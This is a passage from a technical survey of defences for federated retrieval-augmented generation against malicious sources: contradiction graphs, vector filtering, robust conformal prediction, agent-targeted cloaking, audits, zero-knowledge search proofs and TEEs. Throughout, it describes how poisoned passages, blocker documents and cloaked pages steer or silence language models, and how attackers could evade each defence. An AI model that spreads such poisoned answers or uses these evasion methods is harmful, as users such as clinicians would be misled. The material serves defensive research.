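Some of ReliabilityRAG's benefit doesn't come from detecting contradictions. The researchers reversed the result of each contradiction check with a probability of 50%, which made the graph random. Mistral 7B still answered 51% to 55% of the news questions correctly under attack, compared with 60% to 68% when the checks worked normally. It got 12% right when all the passages were in one prompt and the attack was in the last one. A random graph still leaves out many passages, often including the bad one.

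The proofs behind the method depend on how accurate the contradiction test is. If the test makes no mistakes and fewer than half the passages are bad, the method selects exactly the honest passages. If the test is imperfect, the proof holds only when there are enough passages and at most a fifth of them are bad. It also requires the rate of false alarms between honest passages to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest passages. That limit is 6.25% for eight honest passages and about 0.6% for 80, so the test has to be more accurate when the aggregator retrieves more passages.

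Simulations with few passages are more encouraging. When the test had a 5% false alarm rate and missed 20% to 40% of real contradictions, bad passages rarely got into the largest sets until about three of ten passages, or seven of 20, were bad. Both the proof and the simulations assume that errors are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that fools the test once could probably use it against every honest passage.

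ReliabilityRAG's other weakness is that it relies heavily on the top-ranked passages. The 50-passage version draws 20 pairs of passages at random, favouring high ranks. An attack on Mistral 7B in this version succeeded about 22% of the time when the malicious passage was ranked first and 1% when it was ranked last. Reaching first place is hard on the open web, but an aggregator of separately owned sources lacks this protection because each operator ranks its own results.

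The aggregator could instead draw pairs using its reliability estimates as weights. With one passage from each of the six sources in the clinicians' example, F, which publishes false doses, would have a weight of 0.10 / 4.05 = 2.5%. But the medicines register, B, would have a weight of 22%, so if an intruder took it over, about 40% of the pairs would contain the intruder's passage.

### PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel

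Two methods from 2026 look for bad passages by comparing vectors instead of written answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It combines the vectors of each group's passages into one group vector. It then picks the group whose vector has more than half of all the group vectors within the smallest distance, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's three passage vectors. Averaging could blur an exact figure such as a dose.

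The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of bad passages. With one bad passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The main experiments poisoned 20% of the eight passages, rounded down, so they tested the defence against a single bad passage.

Within that limit, PRA-RAG works well against planted falsehoods. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared 1% of the time instead of 46%, and accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 62%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG, but it gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time, compared with 24% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues did not design their method to stop passages that contain instructions.

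The method also did well in a case its proof doesn't cover. With four bad passages among 20, only 49% of the groups of three contain no bad passage, yet attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. None of these attacks was designed to defeat PRA-RAG, so an attacker who knew the method might do more damage.

The certificate is a weak guarantee. It limits how far the attack can turn the combined vector, but for Mistral 7B under the main attack this limit averaged 70 to 80 degrees, close to the roughly 90 degrees between unrelated vectors. Concluding that the chosen group is clean also requires assuming that groups with a bad passage lie apart from the clean ones.

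*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model that reads the question. It subtracts the change that all the passages share, which mostly reflects the topic. This leaves a vector for each passage that should reflect its position on the answer. *RAGSentinel* then finds the centre of these vectors with a *geometric median*, a kind of average that a minority of extreme values can't move far, and keeps the passages closest to the centre, up to half of the total.

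With RAGSentinel, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 11% of responses when one passage in ten was bad, across three models, three question sets and three attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it cut the main attack's success rate from 38% to 3%. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from 78% to 71%, probably because it discards at least half of the passages even when none are bad. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with three for RobustRAG.

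The method's proof allows any number of bad passages below half, but the method breaks down before that point. With two bad passages among ten, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four, wrong answers chosen by the attacker outnumbered correct ones. A second condition in the proof explains this. The spread of the honest passages, multiplied by k / (k − 2b), must stay below a fixed value, where k is the number of passages and b is the number of bad ones. For ten passages, the multiplier is 1.25 with one bad passage and 5 with four, so the spread allowed with four is only a quarter as large.

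The methods differ widely in how many bad passages their proofs allow:

| Method | Bad passages allowed out of ten | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 2, or 4 with a perfect contradiction test | The test's errors are rare and independent |
| PRA-RAG, groups of three | 1 | Groups with a bad passage lie apart from clean groups |
| RAGSentinel | 4 | Honest passages lie close together and bad ones lie apart |

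All three methods flag passages that differ from the majority, even when those passages are correct. If B updated a dose yesterday and every other source still gives the old one, these methods would treat B's correct passage as the attack.

### Counting operators instead of passages

Limits on the number of bad passages give little protection when one operator can supply several. Suppose the aggregator asks A, B, C and F and takes two passages from each. If one of the four operators is bad, two of the eight passages are bad. PRA-RAG allows only one bad passage in eight, as does ReliabilityRAG when its contradiction test is imperfect, so a single bad operator exceeds both limits.

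RAGSentinel allows three bad passages, but the aggregator may not split the prompt evenly among the four operators. If it takes the eight passages with the highest relevance scores, and F's operator has written pages to match common questions, F could fill four or more of the eight places. None of the proofs would then apply, even though the other three operators are honest.

The aggregator can avoid this by grouping passages by operator and getting one answer per group. RobustRAG's design allows this, and RA-RAG already does it. F would then have one vote out of four, however many pages it published.

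Even then, F can outvote the honest sources when they have no answer. Using the coverage figures from the clinicians' example, and assuming that gaps are independent, these are the shares of questions on which F would face each number of other answers:

| Other sources asked | No other answer | One other answer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| A, B, C, D and E | 0.2% | 3.9% | 95.9% |

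If the aggregator queries only the three best sources and F, F at least ties with the honest sources on half of the questions it answers. Adding the outdated handbook D and the retailer's portal E almost removes this problem. They are less reliable, but they would rarely give the same wrong answer as F unless they had copied it.

Counting by operator also works only if the operators are separate. If F's operator runs two more sites under other names, it has three of the six votes. Hidden copying has the same effect, and so does a supplier that several honest sources share.

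### A set of answers that probably contains the right one

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) describes an aggregator that returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer. The set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The aggregator has no information about which sources are bad, but it sets a *declared bound*, the largest number of bad sources that the method must withstand.

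Each source searches its own documents, and a language model at the source scores every candidate answer. The score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the answer, so a low score means the answer looks likely.

If all the sources were honest, the aggregator could use a standard technique called *conformal prediction*. It sends every source the same *calibration questions*, which have known answers, and averages the sources' scores for each correct answer. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest average. For a new question, the aggregator keeps every candidate answer whose average score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, its correct answer's average is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 averages, so the correct answer has a 90% chance of being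 kept.

Bad sources can attack this by reporting low scores during calibration, which lowers the cutoff, and then high scores for the real question, which pushes the correct answer's score above it.

The defence relies on the same sources being honest in both phases. If there are 16 sources and the declared bound is at most two bad ones, at least 14 are honest. There are 137 possible groups of 14 or more sources, and one of them is exactly the honest group. For each group, the aggregator calculates a cutoff from the group's calibration scores and compares it with the group's average score for the candidate. It keeps the candidate if at least one group supports it. Any answer that the honest group supports therefore stays in the set, whatever the bad sources report.

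The paper gives this example: which dry material conducts electricity, copper, wood, glass or rubber? There are nine calibration questions, and the target is 90%, so the cutoff is the highest of the nine averages. Sources 1 and 2 are bad. They report 0.8 for every calibration question and 0.9 for every material. The other 14 report 0 for the calibration questions, and 0 for copper, 0.1 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.3 for rubber. The aggregator sees these scores but doesn't know who is honest. The table shows three kinds of possible honest group, each with 14 members:

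| Possible honest group | Cutoff | Average for copper | Average for wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources 3 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Source 1 or 2, and 13 of the others | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| Sources 1 and 2, and 12 of the others | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.214 |

Sources 3 to 16 support copper because its average equals their cutoff. Wood's average is always 0.1 above the cutoff, and the averages for glass and rubber are even higher, so no group supports any of these three and the aggregator returns only copper.

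A simpler rule, which Dubey and colleagues call deletion, compares the highest possible cutoff with the lowest possible average for each candidate. It would keep wood, because the lowest average, 0.100, is below the highest cutoff, 0.114. But the cutoff is 0.114 if sources 1 and 2 are honest, while the average is 0.100 if they are not.

### How well it worked

The main tests used multiple-choice questions with four options, 16 sources and two bad sources. Every source ran the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, on its own part of the documents. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and the other three question sets are medical. The fourth and fifth columns come from a test in which the bad sources always reported the highest score. In the last two columns, the bad sources reported low scores during calibration and high scores afterwards.

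| Questions | Accuracy of the top answer | Correct answer in set | Average answers left | Questions with one answer left | Correct answer in set, after switching | Plain average, after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86.1% | 91.9% | 1.18 | 83.1% | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| MMLU-Med | 78.7% | 91.5% | 1.49 | 63.4% | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| MedQA-US | 64.1% | 91.3% | 2.31 | 29.8% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
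| MedMCQA | 54.2% | 91.3% | 2.77 | 20.2% | 89.8% | 69.5% |

The new method stays at about 90% in every case, and the small shortfalls are within sampling error. The number of answers left depends mostly on how well the model performs on the subject. The method leaves a single answer for 83% of the science questions and 63% of the MMLU-Med questions, but usually two or more on the harder medical exams.

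The 90% guarantee covers all questions together, so when only one answer remains, it may be correct less than 90% of the time. On MedQA-US, 8.7% of the sets missed the correct answer. If all of those sets contained one answer, 29% of the single answers would be wrong. In the same worst case, just under 10% would be wrong on OpenBookQA. An aggregator should therefore measure the accuracy of single answers separately before presenting them as reliable.

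In simulations, raising the declared bound from two to a more cautious six added only about a fifth of an answer per question, compared with about one under the deletion rule. The higher bound allows 14,893 possible honest groups instead of 137, but each must still support the candidate in both phases. With a bound of two, checking a batch of 667 questions took about 6 milliseconds, not counting retrieval or scoring. The number of groups grows quickly, so the deletion rule may be more practical for large federations with a high bound.

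Another experiment tested a source that starts to lie after building a good record. A false claim planted in a source's documents made that source choose the planted answer on 75% to 94% of OpenBookQA questions. When the claim appeared only after calibration, sets based on the plain average contained the correct answer 78% to 86% of the time, compared with 90% to 91% for the new method.

Removing suspicious sources did not work as well. When each source ran Llama 3.2 3B, dropping the two that made the most mistakes on separate test questions made the answer sets smaller. But in two-thirds of the runs, it also removed answers that the honest sources supported.

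Bad sources can still make the result less useful by reporting high scores during calibration and low scores afterwards, which raises the cutoff and lets wrong answers in. They can't remove the correct answer this way, but when the target is well above the model's accuracy, the set of answers may contain nearly every candidate.

### What the guarantee excludes

The proof assumes the number of separate sources is known. If one party controls three of the 16, a declared bound of two is too low and the guarantee fails.

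The same applies if too many sources fail for ordinary reasons. Dubey and colleagues show how to choose a bound when failures are random. If each of 16 sources fails independently with a probability between 1% and 10%, a bound of two to five, depending on that probability, keeps the chance of more sources failing than the bound allows below 1%. A 90% guarantee then drops to 89% at worst. But several hospitals that use the same search software could all fail at once, so they would need a higher bound.

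The set of sources must also stay fixed. An aggregator that adds a new source has to recalibrate before the guarantee covers that source. The same group of sources must also be honest throughout. If an attacker compromises different sources for different questions, only the deletion rule keeps its guarantee.

The proof assumes that even honest sources keep the same documents, search method and model after calibration. A medicines register that corrects a dose breaks this assumption, even though the correction makes the register more accurate. Frequent recalibration would help, but it requires a supply of questions that have known answers and contain no private details.

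New questions must resemble the calibration questions. If the aggregator calibrates on common drugs, the sets may contain the correct answer much less than 90% of the time for rare ones. Calibrating separately for rare drugs would be better, but checked answers are hardest to find for those questions.

Finally, the method needs a fixed list of candidate answers, and its guarantee doesn't extend to free text. For a question about a dose, the aggregator could list possible doses and add "none of these".

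Each source must also score every candidate, even when it holds nothing relevant, which ordinary search services don't do. If a source returns only passages, the aggregator could presumably run the scoring model on them itself.

### Showing disagreement and declining to answer

Most of the other methods resolve disagreements between sources without showing them. ReliabilityRAG breaks a tie by rank and writes an answer from one side's passages. Quan and colleagues warn that filtering mistakes can give users confidently wrong answers with no visible sign of failure.

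An aggregator that gets one answer from each operator can check whether bad sources could have decided the vote. Suppose the declared bound on bad sources is one, B and C give a limit of 4 grams, and F gives 40. If B were the bad source, the two honest sources would be split, and B would have decided the vote. If A also gives 4 grams, that answer stays ahead whichever source the aggregator removes. In general, the winning answer needs a lead greater than the declared bound to rule this out.

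The same rule applies to an answer that no other source contradicts. If only F has a document on a rare drug, its answer about the dose leads by one vote, which isn't enough with a bound of one. The aggregator should decline to answer, or at least report that it found only one source and could not confirm the dose.

Requiring all the sources to agree would be too strict. In the clinicians' example, F gives wrong answers to 54% of questions, so it alone could block more than half of the assistant's answers. Some attackers want to block answers. Tan and colleagues tested their method against an attack that uses a single "blocker" document to make a system refuse to answer a particular question.

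The aggregator could also use the size of Dubey and colleagues' sets to decide, answering when one candidate is left, showing the candidates when there are two or three, and declining when nearly all remain. With the results above, an assistant that answered only when one candidate was left would not have answered 37% of MMLU-Med questions and 80% of MedMCQA questions. Showing two candidates out of four still gives a clinician something to check.

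Sources can also disagree when none of them is wrong, for example if one gives the dose for adults and another the dose for children. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could look for several large, internally consistent sets of passages, then summarise each view or ask the user a clarifying question. For the paracetamol question, the assistant could ask for the patient's age. If the sources still gave 4 and 40 grams for the same patient, the assistant should show both figures with their sources and leave the decision to the clinician.

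## Checking that searches and scores were computed as declared

An operator can mislead the aggregator without writing a single false document, by changing the search. The aggregator would have trouble noticing if an operator did any of these things:

- searched an old copy of the collection, such as last year's drug doses
- stopped the search early to save computing time, and missed better passages
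- moved some results up, such as those that favour a sponsor
- left out passages that harm its interests
- returned different passages to different callers

Reliability estimates won't always reveal that a source has left out relevant passages. If the retailer's portal E omits every warning about a product the retailer sells, the passages it does return may all be true.

Several checks are available, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

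| Check | What it shows if the source passes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The operator sent these passages in reply to this question | How the operator chose them | Almost none |
| Published commitment | The passages belong to a version that the operator published earlier | Whether the operator left out better passages | New hashes after each update |
| Repeated queries from several identities | The operator gave these callers the same results | Changes that affect all callers equally | At least one extra query per test |
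| Planted test documents | The search finds these documents | How it treats other documents | Someone has to place the documents |
| Hardware attestation | A known program ran on protected hardware | Flaws in the program or the hardware | Protected machines for every query |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The results match the declared search of the committed index | Whether the index is complete | Often seconds of computing per proof |

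### Signatures and commitments

The operator signs a response by using a secret key to compute a signature over the question, the date and the passages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature in about a millisecond or less. If source F's operator later denies that the source gave 40 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol, the aggregator can show the signed response.

A *commitment* is a short published value that binds an operator to one exact version of its data. Operators usually build one with a Merkle tree. The operator runs each passage through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this on the results until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing one character in any passage changes the root.

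The operator publishes the root. When it returns a passage, it adds the fingerprints the aggregator needs to recompute the path from that passage to the root. For a collection of a million passages, each returned passage needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

Suppose the medicines register B publishes a new root whenever it corrects a dose. If it then answers from an old copy, the outdated passage won't match the latest root. This check works only if everyone sees the same latest root. Otherwise, B could show one root to its regulator and another to the aggregator. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu et al., 2026) suggests signed bulletins or transparency logs, which are public lists that operators can add to but not edit.

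### Websites that treat AI agents differently

*Cloaking*, which means showing different content to different visitors, is older than AI search. In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues studied sites that hid their true nature from search engines and security crawlers. In October 2025 the security firm SPLX built test sites that gave one page to ordinary browsers and another to AI crawlers. SPLX reported in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) that this reliably changed what AI search tools read. The test does not show how often real sites use the attack.

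Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) measured this on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Their program requested each page under 15 names, including those of AI agents, other bots and Firefox. The requests otherwise matched those from Chrome.

Many pages change between visits because of new headlines or rotating advertisements. To allow for this, the program also fetched each page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. It counted a page as altered only if the difference was larger than a threshold, set so that the random Chrome visit would exceed it on at most 1% of sites. Without this step, a comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

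| Name given to the site | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the random visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Refusals were much more common than altered text, and most of the alterations also affected the unknown bot. The share of sites that altered text specifically for AI names was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. Many of these sites just sent a version of the page that works without browser scripts.

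Only four sites included text for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Three offered documentation for coding agents or an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI agent a page containing a bank's sponsored text, while people and Googlebot received the page without it. An answer engine that read this page could pass on advertising that its user would not see when visiting the same address.

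The refusal figures probably overstate how often sites refuse a large AI company. The researchers could give their requests the name Claude-User, but could not send them from Anthropic's internet addresses. When they asked Anthropic's own fetching tool for 180 pages they had been refused under that name, it retrieved 77% of them. Most of these sites were apparently blocking impostors. A small aggregator without a recognised address would face the higher refusal rate, and might mistake the refusals for gaps in coverage.

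Altered pages affect models' answers. Chen and colleagues had six open models answer questions from the different versions. They compared answers based on the browser's page with answers based on a page the site had shortened for AI agents. These answers differed materially 61 to 78 percentage points more often than answers based on two browser visits did.

An aggregator can run the same test on its sources. It would send a question under its own name, repeat it through an account that the source's operator can't link to the aggregator, and then repeat it under its own name to measure normal variation. This triples the number of queries for each tested question. In the web study, each page took 18 requests and about a minute, but one 16-core machine covered 19,678 pages in about two hours by testing many sites at once.

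The test is harder in a closed federation, where every caller has a known account. Members could instead compare the signed replies they received to the same question. If the replies differ for the same version of a collection, something other than the documents caused the difference, though the cause might be innocent, such as different access rights.

### Planted documents

Repeated queries can't detect an operator who hides the same documents from everyone. To detect this, the aggregator needs to know some documents that the source should hold. It could ask a trusted contributor to add harmless test documents, or use real ones, such as leaflets that the medicines register is required to publish. It then asks questions that those documents answer.

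A missing document doesn't prove dishonesty, because fast search methods overlook some relevant documents. An honest search that finds 95% of test documents would miss two or three out of 50 on average. If the operator hid a fifth of the collection at random, the same search would find only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% and miss about 12, far too many to blame on chance.

An operator that hides only warnings about its own product would pass the test unless some of the test documents were such warnings. Test documents, like test queries, have to look ordinary so the operator can't recognise them.

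An aggregator can also use planted material to test its own tools. Chen and colleagues made 1,480 test pages from 40 real articles and changed what AI agents would see on them. Their program found 97% of the changes and raised no false alarms on unmodified pages. This shows that the program works, at least on changes like the planted ones, but it doesn't measure how honest real operators are.

### How many searches to audit

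More thorough checks take too much computation to run on every question, so the aggregator can pick questions at random to audit. An audit here means a full check of one search, either through a mathematical proof or by an independent auditor who reruns the search on the committed collection.

Suppose an operator is dishonest on 5% of searches and the aggregator audits 2%. The chance that a given search is both dishonest and audited is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Over 3,000 searches, the probability of catching the operator at least once is:

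1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

Fewer dishonest searches take longer to detect:

| Dishonest searches | Audited searches | Searches until a 95% chance of detection | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 5% | 2% | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 150,000 | 3,000 |

The number of audits an aggregator needs to catch a dishonest operator is about three divided by the share of searches the operator handles dishonestly. Auditing a larger proportion of searches catches the operator sooner but doesn't reduce the number of audits needed.

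An operator can do harm before an audit catches it. If the aggregator audits 2% of searches, the operator completes an average of 49 dishonest searches before the one that is caught, so any penalty has to outweigh the gain from about 50. If all of these searches concern one drug, the aggregator can catch the operator sooner by auditing questions about high-risk drugs more often.

The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict the audits, so the operator must send its answer before the aggregator reveals whether it will audit that search. The aggregator also has to treat a refusal as a failed audit, or a dishonest operator would claim a technical fault whenever it was audited. Because real faults occur, the aggregator could reasonably allow a short delay and a second attempt at proving the same answer.

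### V3DB: a proof when someone asks for one

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short piece of data that proves a computation's result is correct and reveals nothing else about the private data behind it. An operator could use one to show that it searched its collection properly, without disclosing the documents it didn't return.

In V3DB, the operator commits to each version of its collection and answers questions at normal speed. It produces a proof only if someone challenges an answer, which suits random audits. The proof covers a search method that divides the collection into lists of similar passages.

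In one of the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the collection held a million vectors of 128 numbers each, divided into 1,024 lists. To save space, the index stored each vector as eight codes, and each code could take 256 values. The search had five steps:

1. Measure the distance from the question's vector to the centre of each of the 1,024 lists.
2. Choose the eight nearest lists.
3. For each chosen list, prepare tables of the distances that correspond to each possible code.
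4. Estimate the distance to every entry in those lists by adding up eight numbers from the tables.
5. Return the closest entries.

The proof system requires the same number of operations for every question. V3DB therefore gives each list exactly 2,048 slots, moves vectors out of overfull lists, and fills empty slots with dummy entries. In this test it moved 4,461 of the million vectors.

Proving that a list was sorted correctly takes a lot of computation, so V3DB has the operator sort the results outside the proof. The proof then shows that the sorted list contains the same items as the original, that the top results are in order, and that no item further down is closer to the query than they are.

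To compare the two lists, it subtracts every item from a random number and multiplies the results. For example, with the distances 9, 2 and 5 and the random number 20, the original list gives 11 × 18 × 15 = 2,970. The sorted list 2, 5, 9 gives the same product. If the operator had changed the 9 to an 8, the product would be 3,240. Real proofs use enormous numbers, and the operator has to fix both lists before learning the random number, so two different lists have almost no chance of giving the same product.

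This and a similar shortcut for the tables cut the proving time in the largest comparison from 527 seconds to 24. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second. But creating one in that test needed 447 GiB of memory, which may be too much for a small hospital's server.

On the million-vector collection, a proof took 6.4 seconds with the less accurate settings and 29.2 seconds with the more accurate ones. The 60 audits from the example above would take about six minutes and half an hour, respectively.

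The bigger drawback is accuracy, because the compressed codes put the true nearest vector first only 45% to 50% of the time. That vector was among the top 100 results 87% to 96% of the time, so an aggregator could request 100 passages and rank them itself. However, the operator might not want to share so many.

### Atlas: proving a graph search

Large search services usually use a different method, HNSW, whose index is a graph linking each vector to others nearby. The search starts at a fixed point and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the question. Towards the end, it keeps a list of the best candidates and explores the neighbours of each. This is fast and accurate, but the path depends on the question, which is awkward for a proof system that needs a fixed number of operations.

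Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, developed a proof for this kind of search. The operator first commits to the vectors and the links between them. For each question, the proof then shows that:

- every vector and link along the path matches the commitment
- the operator calculated each distance correctly
- each step went to the closest candidate that the search had not yet explored
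- the list of candidates always kept the closest vectors found so far
- the operator did not exclude a vector by falsely marking it as already seen

Three changes make this practical. The operator prepares the committed tables once, so the work needed for each proof depends on the length of the path instead of the size of the collection. Atlas also replaces HNSW's two changing lists of candidates with one list of fixed length, which provably gives the same result. Finally, it combines the separate checks for each step into a few large ones.

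Atlas fixes the number of search steps in advance and applies the same published limit to every question, unlike an operator who secretly stops early. A limit that covers 95% of searches cuts the rest short, but on the collections of whole-number vectors this reduced the share of searches that found the nearest vector by at most 0.8 percentage points.

The table compares the two systems. The researchers used different servers, so small differences in time mean little.

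| System | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Nearest vector ranked first | Time to create a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, cheaper settings | 1 million | 128 | 45% | 6.4 s |
| V3DB, more accurate settings | 1 million | 128 | 50% | 29.2 s |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | Over 90% | 0.80 s |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | Over 90% | 1.98 s |
| V3DB, more accurate settings | 1 million | 960 | 19% | 264 s |
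| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | Over 90% | 36.7 s |

For the first Atlas test, the proof was 16.5 kB and took 40 milliseconds to check. Proving a search of a collection 100 times larger took only about 2.5 times as long. Proving a search of a collection with longer vectors took much longer, partly because that collection also needed a more thorough search.

The times of 0.8 and 2.0 seconds come from image data with short vectors, while text-embedding models often produce longer ones. When Avramov and colleagues built a complete RAG system, a proof took 13.3 seconds, and the answers scored 73.6 F1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut the proof time to 4.3 seconds but lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points across four sets of questions.

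Atlas did better than two other recent systems. On SQuAD, using settings that required less computation, it reached 60.3 F1 with 2.5 seconds of proving, compared with 46.9 F1 and 6.6 seconds for VeriRAG, which, like V3DB, searches lists. The other system, zkRAG, proves graph searches as Atlas does, but took 51.5 seconds on one processor thread, compared with 18.6 for Atlas. zkRAG's proofs also reveal how many steps the search took in each layer of the graph.

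Each proof takes 13.3 seconds, so proving all 3,000 searches in the audit example would take about 11 hours, while proving 60 would take 13 minutes. Even with Atlas, it makes sense for most aggregators to request proofs only for a random sample.

### Tampering before the search begins

Both proofs start from the index that the operator committed to, so they can't detect anything the operator did while building it. If E removes the warnings about its product before publishing the commitment, every later search will pass verification.

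With a graph index, E could hide the warnings without removing them, by building the graph so that no links lead to them. A search run as declared would then never reach them. Avramov and colleagues mention other techniques that can prove the links join vectors that are close together, but Atlas doesn't include those techniques. Planted documents can detect this problem, though in most respects they are a much weaker check than a proof.

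The operator also decides which vector goes with which text. F could give its false passage on paracetamol a vector that matches the most common question about the drug. If the embedding model is public, the aggregator can compute the vector of each returned passage itself and compare, but it can't do this for passages that F doesn't return.

Atlas has a further gap, because its commitment covers vectors and their identifiers but not the passage text. The aggregator would need a second commitment that links each identifier to its text. V3DB includes the returned item in its commitment, so it already makes this link.

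### Protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner can't read the data of programs inside it or change how they run. In *remote attestation*, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint of the published code.

An operator could run its search on protected hardware that supports attestation. Avramov and colleagues mention one system, Onyx, that does this for graph searches. This approach avoids the computation needed for a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the attestation service. Qiu and colleagues add that the protected hardware has to run for every query, whether or not anyone later audits that query.

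Stripelis and colleagues at Flower Labs instead protect the aggregator, the server that merges the sources' passages, by running it inside a TEE. The aggregator accepts only verified sources. In the most secure version, it sends the passages in encrypted form to a large model that also runs in a TEE.

Merging results on an attested server protects the sources from an aggregator that might copy their documents or tamper with the merging. It doesn't show that the sources searched as declared, because they run their searches outside that server. A source could stop its search early or leave out a passage, and the server would merge whatever it received.

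With a small model running on ordinary processors in the TEE, answering a question took about 43 seconds on average. With a model of 235 billion parameters on a protected graphics processor, it took about 25 seconds, and accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 39% to 78%. The paper doesn't report times for the same models without protection, so it is unclear how much time the protection adds.

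A third version uses an outside model, Amazon's Nova Micro, for a second opinion, which raised the small model's accuracy on the exam questions from 39% to 57%. Amazon doesn't need to see the retrieved documents, but it presumably has to see the question, which could be a problem if a clinician includes details about a patient.

The design assumes that the hardware works as intended and excludes *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. The paper cites two such attacks, Foreshadow and SgxPectre, that extracted secrets from Intel's protected environments. A federation using TEEs would have to install security updates promptly and refuse connections from machines running outdated versions.

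### A public record of reliability scores

The sources also have to trust the aggregator to score them fairly. A source that loses points gets fewer places in the prompt, so an aggregator could secretly lower a competitor's scores or raise a partner's.

Lu and colleagues keep their reliability and usefulness scores in a *smart contract*, a program that the nodes of a blockchain run and check jointly. Each operator registers a public key, and the contract gives its source a starting score. An update then works as follows:

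1. The aggregator sends the question to the selected sources, along with a *state digest*, a hash of the question and those sources' current scores.
2. Each source computes the digest itself. If the two match, it signs the digest and returns the signature with its passages.
3. The language model writes an answer, and the aggregator receives feedback and calculates new scores.
4. The aggregator sends the new scores, the digest and the signatures to the contract.
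5. The contract checks the signatures, stores the scores and adds an entry to a public log.

Anyone can read the log and see when each score changed and which question led to the change.

The weak point is the step between the feedback and the contract. In the published pseudocode, the contract checks that the lists have the same length, that each source exists and that each signature matches the digest. It then stores the scores it received without recalculating them or comparing them with the old ones.

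The signatures don't solve this, because the sources sign before the model writes an answer. They agree to take part in the update without knowing their new scores. An aggregator could therefore lower B's score from 15.8 to 5 after a correct answer, and the contract would accept it.

B could see the change in the log and complain. A large drop after a correct answer would be easy to challenge, but many small drops might look like ordinary variation. To check the small drops, an auditor would need the passages, the model and its settings. Even then, a correct recalculation could give a slightly different result, because the Shapley calculation uses random samples of sentences.

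The aggregator could also reuse old signatures. The pseudocode checks them against the digest the aggregator submits, but not whether that digest is current or was already used for an earlier update. Lu and colleagues suggest an optional fix, in which the aggregator records each question on the blockchain before sending it out and the contract accepts feedback on it only once. This record would also reveal an aggregator that often sent questions to a source but never reported the source's good results.

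A more complete solution would run the scoring program in a TEE like the one at Flower Labs and have the contract accept only scores with a valid attestation. The sources would then know that the declared program had calculated the scores, although someone could still give it false feedback.

### When a source withholds its signature

A source can also abuse the process by refusing to sign when it knows its own passage is false, even though it doesn't yet know what the final answer will be. In the clinicians' example, F answers 60 of every 100 questions, 6 correctly and 54 incorrectly. Suppose each answer raises or lowers its score by 0.12 points, as in the earlier calculation. If F signs every reply, its score falls from 10 to 4.24. If it signs only the six correct ones, its score rises to 10.72.

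The contract can't lower F's score without a signature. The pseudocode also cancels the whole update as soon as it finds an invalid signature, so F could use one to block updates for every other source in the same batch.

The aggregator can prevent both problems by checking each signature when the passages arrive and discarding any passage without a valid one. Withholding a signature would then have the same effect as not answering. The workflow requires every selected source to sign, but it doesn't include this step.

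Honest sources may also occasionally refuse to sign. Several aggregators can share one contract, and if one of them updates a score while another is sending out a question, the sources will compute a different digest. The aggregator should then send a new digest before it treats any source as uncooperative.

### The cost of the blockchain

Updating one source on Ethereum cost 2.6 cents at October 2025 prices. Updating 20 sources together cost 22.7 cents, or 1.1 cents each. But the pseudocode as written accepts only one digest per batch, and each digest covers one question, so the 1.1-cent price applies only when a single question updates 20 sources.

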